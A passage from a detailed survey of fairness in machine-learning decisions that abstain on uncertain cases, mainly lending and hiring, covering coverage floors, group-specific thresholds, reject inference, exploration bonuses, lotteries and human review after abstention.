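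Published research is little help in setting the size of c. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) comes close to the right framework, with separate losses for the decision-maker and the people it decides about, and a weight for fairness. Raising that weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate if fairness means reducing the losses of the worst-off group, but it may lead the institution to accept fewer people from the better-off group if fairness means narrowing the gap between groups. The analysis assumes that acceptance never leaves a person worse off than rejection, which is doubtful for a borrower who defaults and loses her home.

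### Coverage floors and separate thresholds

An institution that cannot put a price on being undecided can limit how many people it leaves undecided. A coverage floor requires the model to decide at least a set share of cases in every group:

**P(decided | group g) ≥ floor, for every group g**

Some limit of this kind is necessary, because a model that may abstain freely can reach near-perfect accuracy by deciding almost no cases. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of methods for handling uncertainty, makes this point and finds that abstaining lowered error rates but did not balance predictions between groups. In one comparison, methods that never abstained did best on five of the six fairness measures.

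A single confidence threshold will rarely give every group the same coverage. Sahoo and colleagues prove that coverage is equal at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. Independence is unlikely in screening because, as Sargeant and colleagues note, uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Coverage may still match by chance at a particular threshold, but otherwise the lender needs a separate threshold for each group to make coverage equal.

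Requiring equal coverage can force a lender to decide cases it is unsure about. The lender decided 90 per cent of cases in group A and 40 per cent in group B. To raise group B to 90 per cent, it must decide 50 of the 60 cases it was unsure about. At 70 per cent accuracy, 15 of those decisions will be wrong, and the model's accuracy in group B will drop from 95 to about 81 per cent. The lender could also equalise coverage by lowering group A to 40 per cent, but that would leave 450 more people undecided and help nobody. A floor on coverage rules out that option. A lender that meets the floor by accepting 15 mistakes to spare 50 people a referral is acting as if d + c were at least 0.3.

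Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, combined fixed coverage with a fairness condition. They regard penalty weights such as c as hard to choose, so the user sets the share of cases to decide in each group, written α below, and the method finds the most accurate rule that satisfies two conditions:

**P(decided | group g) = α for group g**

**P(yes | decided, group g) = P(yes | decided)**

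The solution gives each group its own abstention band. Schreuder and Chzhen proved limits on how far a rule can miss these targets when it is estimated from a given number of records. They tested the method on the Adult data and on German credit records.

The second condition counts only decided cases, so it is safe only if the user also chooses equal values of α. The lender's original model would pass with values of 0.9 and 0.4, although its approval rate among all applicants was more than twice as high in group A as in group B. Even with equal values, the people sent to the fallback may fare differently, and Schreuder and Chzhen warn that the fallback must be fair too. According to Lenders and colleagues, the method also handles only one division of people into two groups, such as men and women.

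### Limits on harm to any group

Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, added a limit on errors. Their method starts with an existing model and minimises mistakes among the decided cases, subject to three limits:

- the gap between groups, for example in approval rates, is at most ε;
- the share of each group left undecided is at most δ;
- each group's error rate among decided cases is at most (1 + η) times its error rate under the original model.

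Setting η to zero gives what the paper calls "no harm". The gap in approval rates is calculated over all applicants, including those left undecided, so the model can't raise a group's approval rate by withholding decisions from members who would likely be refused.

These limits can conflict. Suppose the share of qualified people is 30 percentage points higher in one group than in the other, and the original model is wrong about 10 per cent of people in each. If the lender wants approval rates within 5 points of each other without raising either group's error rate, Yin and colleagues' theorem gives the smallest share of the more qualified group that it must be willing to leave undecided:

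**δ ≥ 1 − (1 + 0.05 + 0.1 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.056**

If a lender accepts a gap of 10 points, no one in the less qualified group has to be left undecided. A lender that objects to leaving more of one group undecided could require equal abstention rates, but Yin and colleagues show that this raises the overall error rate.

The method can also reverse some of the model's decisions. In one of the paper's examples, the model accepts 30 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of another, and the lender wants a gap of at most 10 points while leaving at most 10 per cent of each group undecided. Leaving 10 per cent of the second group undecided lowers its acceptance rate to 60 per cent, and rejecting another 20 per cent whom the model had accepted lowers it to 40, but nobody in the first group gains anything. The example ignores accuracy, and in the full method the error limits discourage such reversals.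 But when the method abstains or reverses decisions, it starts with the people about whom the model is least confident, so applicants who are hard to classify can be left undecided or rejected to make two large groups look more equal.

"No harm" here means only that a group's accuracy does not fall among the people the model still classifies. Suppose a model is right about 90 people in a group of 100, then abstains on 20 of them, 18 of whom it had classified correctly. It is now right about 72 of 80, which is still 90 per cent, so the group has not been harmed by this standard. Yet 18 people who would have had a correct answer immediately now have to wait for one. The cap on abstention limits how many people wait, but the standard does not count the wait as a harm.

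Yin and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with two groups in each and abstention caps of up to 30 per cent. It generally narrowed gaps more than two earlier methods while losing less accuracy. The guarantee applies fully only to the training data, because the calculation requires everyone's true outcome. For new applicants, two neural networks imitate the method's choices. They reproduced 76 to 98 per cent of these in training, and in some tests a group's accuracy fell slightly below its original level.

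### Making confidence mean the same thing in every group

Some uncertainty exists only because a score means different things for different people. The market traders described earlier, for example, repaid far more often than employees with the same score. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, try to train such differences out of the model. Their target, called sufficiency, is that once the model has summarised a person's record, knowing her group should add nothing to the prediction:

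**P(repays | summary, group a) = P(repays | summary, group b)**

During training, the method fits a small predictor for each group, using the same summaries. It then compares how well each person's outcome is predicted by their own group's predictor and by a randomly chosen group's. If their own group's predictor does better on average, the summaries are still missing something about group membership, and training adds a penalty proportional to the difference. In the lender's case, this would push the model to find whatever distinguishes traders from employees.

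Lee and colleagues prove that if scores are calibrated within every group, raising the confidence threshold always raises accuracy for every group. It also raises precision, the share of yes predictions that are correct. Calibration within every group therefore rules out the falling accuracy that Jones and colleagues found in some groups.

The experiments compared ordinary training, the new method, and group DRO, which Jones and colleagues had used to train for the worst group. The table shows the gap in precision between two groups, averaged over all levels of coverage.

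| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (altered) | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

The new method had the smallest gap every time. Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on the X-rays, although it had raised the worst group's accuracy on them in Jones and colleagues' study. The two studies measured different things, and training for the worst group's loss doesn't guarantee equal precision. The most impressive result, on Adult, is also the most artificial, because Lee and colleagues created the problem by deleting all but 50 of the high earners of one sex. Their method also lowered average accuracy across coverage levels on Adult from about 93 to 89 per cent, though accuracy held steady or rose on the other three datasets.

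Sufficiency does not equalise coverage. In the admissions example, an assessor who correctly discounted noisy marks left far more foreign applicants than home applicants without a decision. The assessor's estimates already mean the same thing in both groups, so this method has nothing to correct. The theorem also does not cover the share of good applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, which can rise even as accuracy improves.

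Shah and colleagues adapted the approach to predicted amounts, such as medical costs. Among cases with the same model summary, they require the average outcome and its spread to be the same in every group. On their medical data, one version of the method reduced the error for men, averaged over coverage levels, by 31 per cent. The gap between men and women shrank from 0.0079 to 0.0051, but this could be luck, because the gap had varied by about 0.004 between training runs. On the crime data, errors fell by 14 per cent for communities where at least a fifth of residents were Black and rose slightly for the others.

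### Abstaining on predictions that look unfair

All these methods abstain mainly when confidence is low, so they can miss a borrower who would repay but whom the model confidently expects to default. Lenders and colleagues (2025) designed a system that can refer such cases to a person. It runs two checks on each prediction before assessing confidence.

The first check searches for subgroups that the model treats differently from similar people of another race or sex. In the census data, for instance, it found that the model predicted low incomes more often for Black women in their thirties who worked in management than for other managers of that age. If a person belongs to such a subgroup, the second check compares her with the ten most similar white men in the training data and the ten most similar people from other groups. If the share of high earners among the white men is at least 30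 percentage points greater, the system marks her low prediction as unfair. It then combines this result with the model's confidence:

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Looks fair | Keep the prediction | Abstain |
| Looks unfair | Abstain | Reverse the prediction |

The threshold for "confident" differs between the rows. The system reverses predictions that look both unfair and doubtful because they are probably wrong, and because it may find more unfair predictions than it can refer.

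In the earlier census test with a random forest, ordinary abstention had widened the gap in missed high earners to 40 points. The new system cut it to about 20. Its accuracy was 80 per cent, three points lower than with ordinary abstention and two points higher than with no abstention. The effects were smaller on the Wisconsin court records, which Lenders and colleagues attribute to an overly strict test for unfairness.

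The system also tells the reviewer why it referred a case. It referred two Black women in management for the same reason. Many of the men it compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep her low prediction. The men it compared with the second woman matched her in education and hours, so a reviewer might overturn her low prediction. Lenders and colleagues did not test whether real reviewers use the explanations this way.

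This design deliberately leaves some cases undecided for the applicants' benefit. It sends an applicant to review instead of confidently refusing her, which helps only if she loses less by waiting than she stands to gain from a second look. If half the people in her group drop out while waiting for review, the system may do her little good.

### Letting larger groups settle small ones

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reverses the usual treatment of small groups. Its classifier gives them an answer and abstains on certain large groups instead. It begins by putting people with identical recorded features together. For each set of N people, T of whom repaid, it represents the unknown repayment rate by a probability distribution:

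**repayment rate ~ Beta(T + 1, N − T + 1)**

The distribution is wide when N is small and narrow when N is large. The classifier uses it to test whether it is plausible that everyone in a new sample of N such people would repay, and whether it is plausible that no one would. If only one of these outcomes is plausible, the classifier predicts it for everyone in the set. If neither is plausible, as with the 126 COMPAS defendants described earlier, the classifier abstains.

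If three of six people repaid, both answers remain plausible, and an ordinary confidence threshold would leave these six undecided. The new classifier instead uses the larger groups they belong to, such as self-employed people or women over 50. The number of yes answers in each larger group must also be plausible given that group's record, and an optimisation program searches for a set of answers that satisfies all these conditions.

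This method would give the oyster farmer an answer. The program favours answers that match a small group's own record, with a weight equal to the logarithm of the estimated odds times the logarithm of N + 1. The farmers' record of three repayments out of three gives odds of 4 to 1 and a weight of about 1.9, while the teachers' record of 100 out of 100 gives a weight of about 21. The farmers' record counts in her favour, but the larger groups can override it much more easily than they can override the teachers' record. This is a milder form of the merging that the paper criticises in ordinary models.

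One group in the Adult data shows how this can help. Of 103 highly educated, married, non-white women with office jobs, 34 had high incomes. A decision tree and a neural network predicted that none did, whereas the new classifier predicted that ten did.

The rule for abstaining is harder to defend in screening. Suppose 900 of 1,000 earlier borrowers with identical records repaid. The classifier abstains on the next such applicant because it is implausible that all of a new 1,000 would repay, and equally implausible that none would. Chow's rule with d = 0.2 would approve her and be right nine times in ten. Such abstentions help explain why the classifier left undecided half of the people in the Adult data and 11 per cent of those in a set of bank marketing records. Adding an applicant cost would make many of these abstentions hard to justify.

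The accuracy results are also weaker than they look, because the classifier was built using the outcomes of everyone in the test. On COMPAS, it was correct for 77.6 per cent of the people it classified, while the other models were correct for at most 68.7 per cent of the same people. But the 5,388 people in the data were spread over 1,485 combinations of features, with an average of fewer than four people per combination, so a person's own outcome could strongly influence the prediction about her. The paper argues that its method cannot overfit in the usual sense, but leaves a test on unseen people to future work.

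Such a test matters most for the people the method is supposed to help. When an applicant's combination of features is absent from the data, the classifier tries both answers and abstains if both are plausible. Adding one person to a large group seldom makes the group's total implausible, so the classifier may still often abstain on the most unusual applicants.

### Which methods reach people without a group?

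Most of these methods require data on who belongs to which group, which a lender may not have or may not be allowed to use. The table shows when each method needs group labels.

| Method | What it controls | Group labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant cost, d + c | Total expected cost | Not needed | c is hard to measure |
| Coverage floor with separate thresholds | Share decided in each group | For each decision | Can force bad guesses |
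| Schreuder and Chzhen | Coverage and approvals among decided cases | For each decision | Depends on a fair fallback |
| Yin and colleagues | Gaps, abstentions and errors | In training | Reverses some decisions |
| Lee and colleagues; Shah and colleagues | Meaning of the score | In training | Coverage can stay unequal |
| Group DRO | Worst group's loss | In training | No control over coverage |
| Lenders and colleagues | Predictions that look unfair | For each decision | No test with real reviewers |
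| *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* | Conflicts with past data | Not essential | Leaves large mixed groups undecided |

Labels needed only in training are easier to manage, because the lender can use a research sample and never ask new applicants about their race. Someone still has to collect that sample, and it has to include enough people from each group.

Coverage is hard to measure and thresholds are hard to set for small groups, even with perfect labels. Suppose a lender has 25 people from one group in its test data and decides 15 of their cases. Coverage is 60 per cent, but a 95 per cent interval runs from about 39 to 79 per cent, so the lender cannot tell whether it is meeting a floor of 75 per cent. If it sets a separate threshold to reach 80 per cent coverage, that threshold depends on the scores of the five or six least confident cases, and replacing a few people in the sample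 could change it a lot.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that standard checks often report noise as unfairness in small groups, while fixed limits can miss real gaps in large ones. He proposes tests that adapt to the size of the group and identify when there is too little data to detect a gap. These tests make an audit's findings better reflect the evidence, but a lender still needs a threshold for the 25 people. The lender could pool them with a larger group, which would make the estimate more stable but might hide how they differ.

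Finer groups also leave out people whose group nobody thought to define. A coverage floor for women or migrants does nothing specifically for the 63-year-old graduate in a part-time manual job, or for the woman with credit files under two surnames. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* comes closest to including the graduate, because it checks every combination of the recorded features. It cannot help the woman with two files, because no recorded feature shows that half her history is missing.

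The applicant cost applies to both applicants without any group label. It makes the lender less willing to keep them waiting, but it adds no information about either. If the woman's chance of repaying is estimated at 0.6 because the bureau found only eight months of her history, a higher c may just mean she is refused sooner. A higher c changes nothing for a migrant who has no credit file and therefore no score.

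## Can a system learn about the people it is unsure of?

If the lender described earlier refuses the oyster farmer, it will still have only three oyster farmers in its records next year. Meanwhile, it will approve teachers and learn a little more from each one. Changing costs and thresholds affects how the lender uses its estimates but doesn't improve them. To learn more about oyster farmers, it has to lend to some of them or collect other information.

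As with the mortgage applicants discussed earlier, the lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. Its data therefore has selective labels (a "label" is the outcome a machine learning model learns to predict). *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications to LendingClub, an American online lender, in 2012. LendingClub made 53,367 loans, so it never learned whether the other 86 per cent of applicants would have repaid.

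Selective labels allow underestimates to persist. A lender that overestimates how likely oyster farmers are to repay lends to them, sees the defaults and lowers its estimate, but one that underestimates them refuses them and gets no repayment data that could correct the error.

### Why retraining does not solve the problem

Lenders regularly retrain their models, but the new data describe people like those they already accept. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of one type and the rest are of another, and the model is so simple that it can raise its score for one type only by lowering it for the other. If the lender starts with a slight preference for the smaller type, it accepts only those people. They all repay, so retraining strengthens the preference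 as far as the model allows, and the model confidently predicts that the other nine in ten will default. Trained on everyone's outcomes, the model would have treated the two types alike and accepted them all. A better model would avoid this problem, but the example shows that retraining can make an error worse even when the applicants never change.

The lender's accuracy figures may barely reflect what its model misses by learning only from accepted borrowers. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that accuracy falls only slightly when loan models are trained this way.

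Refusal also keeps people's files thin, since someone who can't get credit can't build a record of repaying it. A low score can also help to cause the default it predicts. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used a 14-day cut-off that determines whether an extra enquiry from a lender counts towards a borrower's score. One more counted enquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This had no effect on default among people with clean records, but it raised the two-year default rate by 3.2 percentage points among those with past credit problems. In that group, at least 13 per cent of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling. A lender that judges a score by how well it separates defaulters from other borrowers will treat these extra defaults as evidence that the score works.

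### Guessing how rejected applicants would have done

Many lenders try to estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The simplest method counts them all as defaulters. The hard cut-off method scores them with the existing model and counts those below a certain score as defaulters. Parcelling divides them into score bands and assigns each band a default rate, usually higher than the rate among accepted borrowers with similar scores. Reweighting leaves the rejected applicants' outcomes blank and gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them.

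These methods are hard to test because lenders rarely have real outcomes to compare with the guesses. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses real outcomes from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. The researchers trained models on Monedo's ordinary records and tested them on the random group. The last column below shows the default rate among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 per cent.

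| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Default rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, assigns outcomes only to rejected applicants with very high or very low scores, retrains the model and repeats the process. It reduced defaults by less than two percentage points. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some specialists attribute any benefit from such methods to chance, while others expect moderate gains. The Spanish results slightly favour the second view.

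Inference was more useful for measuring how good a score was. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested models only on accepted borrowers, their estimates of the AUC were typically wrong by about 0.12. They then used an existing score to set the odds of each rejected applicant's outcome, filled in the outcomes at random many times, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error to 0.01.

People who are hard to classify may gain least from these methods. Self-learning adds only the clearest cases to the data. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) proposes a method that also screens out unusual records before assigning outcomes. The lender could therefore exclude the oyster farmer, and the method meant to correct for her absence could then exclude her again.

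Statisticians can sometimes correct for missing outcomes if they have a shadow variable, a fact that predicts repayment but played no direct part in the decision to accept. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) proves that a lender with a well-designed scorecard will have no such variable in its records. The scorecard already uses any recorded fact that predicts repayment in a form it can use, so that fact affects who gets a loan.

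He demonstrates the problem with a study he co-wrote in 2013, which covered 9,780 applications to a German bank. The study used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address as the shadow variable, but this barely predicted repayment, so the data could not show how good the bank was at picking borrowers. His rough 95 per cent range put the bank's odds of accepting a good borrower at between 1.6 and about 630,000 times its odds of accepting a similar bad one.

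The bank had accepted 63.4 per cent of existing customers but only 6.5 per cent of new ones, so about 250 accepted newcomers had to represent some 3,600 rejected ones. One accepted applicant had to represent 307 people.

A lender can account for its uncertainty about rejected applicants by estimating a range for each one's chance of repaying instead of a single value. Valdrighi and colleagues assume that this chance changes only gradually with the credit score, so the repayment rate of borrowers just above the cut-off limits what is plausible just below it. In their lending simulation, the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to about eight percentage points, and the resulting model stayed close to one trained on everyone's outcomes. But the lender has to know how fast repayment can change with the score, and it can't learn this from the accepted borrowers' data. The researchers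 suggest estimating it by accepting a few applicants at random.

### When a fairness test sees only accepted people

Selective labels can also hide unequal treatment. A common test, called equality of opportunity, compares the share of each group's good borrowers who get a loan. Suppose two groups each have 100 good borrowers, and the lender approves 80 in one group and 40 in the other. The real gap is 40 percentage points. But the lender can identify good borrowers only among the people it approved, so it measures an approval rate of 100% for both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap measured this way is always zero.

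Predicting the missing outcomes helps only if the predictions are accurate. If a lender rejects 60 per cent of a group and underestimates the rejected applicants' repayment rate by 10 percentage points, its estimate for the whole group will be 6 points too low (0.6 × 10).

The researchers' method therefore predicts missing outcomes and also penalises the lender for separating accepted and rejected applicants too sharply. To avoid the penalty, the lender has to approve some people it would otherwise refuse. In a simulation, borrowers had credit scores from 1 to 10, which rose after a repayment and fell after a default. Four existing methods left gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 in equality of opportunity. The new method cut the gap to 0.03, slightly below the 0.05 achieved by a method that had access to every outcome. The lender made less money as a result. Its funds started at 1,000 and averaged about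 1,250 instead of about 1,625.

The method did less well in a simulation of school admissions based on Brazilian exam data, where it reduced the gap between groups to 0.12, from between 0.14 and 0.18. In both cases, the applicants followed simple rules that the researchers had written, so the results are weak evidence about real institutions.

### A bonus for uncertainty

Approving or examining some uncertain cases in order to learn from them is called exploration. One way to choose the cases is the upper confidence bound, which ranks people by an optimistic estimate:

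**score = estimate + α × uncertainty**

The second term is the bonus, and α sets its size. If the uncertainty is the standard error of the estimate and α is 1.96, the score is the top of a 95 per cent confidence interval. Suppose an employer wants to estimate how likely each of two candidates is to be hired if interviewed. It has interviewed 600 people with records like the first candidate's and hired 180 of them, but it has interviewed only 20 people with records like the second's and hired five.

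| | Hired / interviewed | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 180 / 600 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Second candidate | 5 / 20 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Second, if later results are the same | 50 / 200 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Second, if later results are better | 80 / 200 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

The first candidate has the higher estimate, but the bonus gives the second one the interview. A cautious employer that ranked people by the bottom of the interval would have scored them 0.26 and 0.06. The last two rows show the results after the employer using the bonus has interviewed 180 more people like the second candidate. If it hires them at the same rate as before, most of the bonus disappears and such candidates fall behind again. If it hires them at a higher rate, they lead on their estimate alone.

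The bonus does little for people when the uncertainty about them is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the outcome itself. The loan applicant with 5,000 similar predecessors would get a bonus of only about 0.01.

### Li, Raymond and Bergman's hiring study

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested the bonus on 88,666 job applications to a large American company from January 2016 to April 2019. The jobs were in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their CVs, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

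The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose from the 39,947 that followed. The ordinary model ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The other added a bonus for having an unusual record:

**bonus = 1.96 × √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))**

Here x is the list of an applicant's features, x̄ is the average, and V measures the features' total variation across everyone in the past data. With one feature, the bonus is 1.96 times the applicant's distance from the average, in standard deviations, divided by the square root of the number of past interviews. The company had interviewed 2,617 people in the training period, so someone three standard deviations from the average would get a bonus of about 0.11, and someone one standard deviation away would get about 0.04.

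Each model chose as many people as the recruiters had. Hiring yield is the share of interviewees who receive and accept a job offer.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hiring yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary prediction | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Prediction with bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of the applicants. They were a far smaller share of the people the ordinary model chose and a far larger share of those chosen by the model with the bonus. The yields for the two models are estimates because recruiters never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues dealt with these missing outcomes in three ways.

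The first comparison covered only people whom the company had interviewed. It set the top half according to each model against the top half according to a third model, which imitated the recruiters. The company had hired 17 per cent of the people whom the bonus model placed in the top half but the imitation did not, and 6 per cent of those whom only the imitation placed there. These are real outcomes, but they don't cover the people recruiters turned away.

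The second approach was to reweight the interviewees, so that if recruiters had interviewed one in ten people with a certain kind of record, each interviewee counted for ten. The estimates of 27 and 32 per cent come from this method, which assumes that recruiters had no useful information that the researchers lacked. That is plausible, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised details as the researchers.

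The third approach used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. Some recruiters were much more lenient than others, so some applicants got an interview only because a lenient recruiter read their application. Of these borderline applicants, the company hired 8.5 per cent of those to whom the bonus model gave high scores and 6.3 per cent of those with low scores. The difference favours the bonus model but could easily be due to chance. Applicants picked for interview by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those picked by lenient ones, which supports the assumption behind reweighting. However, the evidence that the yield nearly tripled comes only from the second approach.

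The bonus did not depend entirely on race. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, Black and Hispanic applicants still made up 14 per cent of those chosen. The researchers also gave the ordinary model a quota that matched the applicant pool. Its estimated yield fell to about 10 per cent, partly because it had to choose roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch of 100, however strong or weak the batch was.

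These results all come from a simulation on one company's past data, so nobody got an interview because of the bonus. The models could learn only from people they and the recruiters had both chosen. Over the 16 months, neither model showed any sign of learning, although learning is the main argument for exploration. Learning appeared only in a further simulation, in which the researchers made one group's applicants steadily better. The bonus model detected the improvement sooner than the ordinary model. When the researchers made a minority group's applicants worse instead, the bonus model chose far fewer of them.

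Being hired is also different from doing the job well. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had performance ratings. The available records suggest that people the models favoured did at least as well as those recruiters favoured, but there are too few records to be sure. If the company's managers undervalue people with unusual backgrounds at interview, a model trained on hiring decisions will learn to do the same.

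### Getting more information first

Employers risk less than lenders when they explore. An employer that interviews an unsuitable accountant loses a few hours, while a lender that explores by lending can lose the whole loan. The lender may do better to gather more information before deciding.

In an earlier example, half of the applicants with a score of 0.6 actually had a 0.95 chance of repaying, and the other half had a 0.25 chance. Suppose a bank statement or a record of rent payments shows which half an applicant belongs to. As before, a bad loan costs the lender 5 and a lost customer costs 1. Without the extra record, the lender refuses everyone, at an average cost of 0.6. With it, the lender approves the first half, at an average cost of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, and refuses the second half, also at an average cost of 0.25. Checking the record therefore saves 0.35 per applicant before the cost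 of the check. Lending to thousands more people with the same score would not produce this saving, because the lender still could not tell the two halves apart.

The lender still has to learn how the new data relate to repayment. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a model that uses bank statements to score small businesses in Malaysia. The researchers trained it on approved businesses, then used it to score 264 rejected ones. It rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk, which the paper presents as evidence that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk. This reasoning is partly circular. The rejected businesses' bank statements did resemble those of approved businesses that got into trouble, but nobody knows how many of the 264 would have repaid.

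For employers, the equivalent is a work sample, such as asking the accountant to find the errors in a set of accounts. In the admissions example, with a cut-off of 1, the assessor accepted 13 per cent of home applicants but only 4 per cent of foreign ones, whose marks were noisier. If everyone also completed a task that measured quality with an error of 0.75, half the error in the foreign applicants' marks, and the assessor combined the task result and the mark in the best way, acceptance would rise to about 14 per cent for home applicants and 11 per cent for foreign ones. The foreign applicants would gain much more because the assessor knew less about them. This gain depends on the task being equally accurate for both groups, which a test full of local tax rules would not be.

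Applicants who give a lender extra information lose some privacy. A bank statement can reveal a person's medical bills, her religion and whom she sends money to. If the lender asks for one only when it is unsure of an applicant, people who are hard to classify have to reveal more than everyone else to get the same loan. Making the request optional only partly solves this, because the lender may assume that people who refuse have something to hide. The lender could reduce the intrusion by keeping only a few details from the statement, such as monthly income and whether rent was paid on time.

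### Choosing by lottery

A lender can also approve a random share of the applicants it is unsure of. Suppose it normally refuses 1,000 of them a month, but now approves 50 by lottery. If 30 of the 50 repay, the estimated repayment rate for the whole 1,000 is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 46 to 74 per cent. After a year of monthly lotteries with the same repayment rate, the interval narrows to between 56 and 64 per cent. Bücker had to guess why some of the German bank's applicants got loans and others didn't, but a lender that runs a lottery doesn't, because it knows each person's chance of winning.

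A small lottery may be enough to reveal whether there is a problem. In tests on three real-world datasets, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2 to 5 per cent of rejected applicants showed how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. They also found that a lender that looks only at accuracy would choose not to hold such a lottery, but that the benefit appears when the lender measures the quality of its rejections.

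A lender that uses a lottery learns slowly about rare applicants. If only 20 oyster farmers apply in a year, a 5 per cent lottery picks about one of them. Ranking applicants by the upper confidence bound would put the oyster farmers near the top of the list. But a lottery gives someone whom every lender's model rejects another chance each time she applies.

The main objection to lending by lottery is that it harms winners who can't repay. At Monedo, 66 per cent of the randomly approved borrowers fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 per cent of those approved normally. The company normally accepted between 20 and 40 per cent of applicants, so the default rate among those it would have rejected was probably between 73 and 84 per cent. A lottery open to everyone it rejected would have given most of its loans to people who could not repay them.

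Limiting the lottery to uncertain cases reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If applicants have a 0.6 chance of repaying, 40 in every 100 winners will still default. Duarte and Fonseca's results suggest that, for people with past credit problems, the damage to their scores could lead to further defaults. A lender could start with smaller loans and choose not to report these defaults to the credit bureaus, since it made the loans partly for its own research.

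## Does human review put it right, and what does the law require?

A lender that does not want to lend by lottery can send its uncertain cases to an analyst. This helps only if the analyst makes enough fewer errors than the model to justify the referral. For the applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying, the model's guess would be wrong 40 per cent of the time. If a referral counts as 0.2 of an error, sending her to an analyst is worthwhile only if the analyst is wrong less than 20 per cent of the time. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents, points out that the share of cases referred does not measure how those cases turn out.

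*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, treats human review as weak evidence of a sound system unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct it. They also need to avoid adding bias of their own. For the lender, that means four things:

- The analyst has time to read the bank statements.
- She has information the model lacked, such as the credit file under the applicant's former surname.
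- She can approve the loan herself, and her manager doesn't blame her for every default while ignoring the good borrowers she turns away.
- She doesn't judge some groups more harshly than others.

### People who decide after a model abstains

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people decide as usual when a model abstains. They gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own treatment. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For 134 of the clinicians, the software hid predictions likely to mislead them and instead displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The other 125 saw every prediction. The results below cover only the predictions the software was set to hide,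 about 89 per cent of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only two among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference.

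A loan analyst might similarly count a model's abstention against an applicant. The study can't show this, because its software hid predictions already known to be mostly wrong, whereas a lender's model abstains when it is unsure. But the study suggests that a lender should test its analysts on cases they know the model has declined to decide, because their accuracy on ordinary files may be a misleading guide to their accuracy on these.

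An online experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) was more encouraging. People were paid to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. In the first stage, 1,501 participants saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. When the estimate was 0.5, no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62 per cent of the time. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had copied it.

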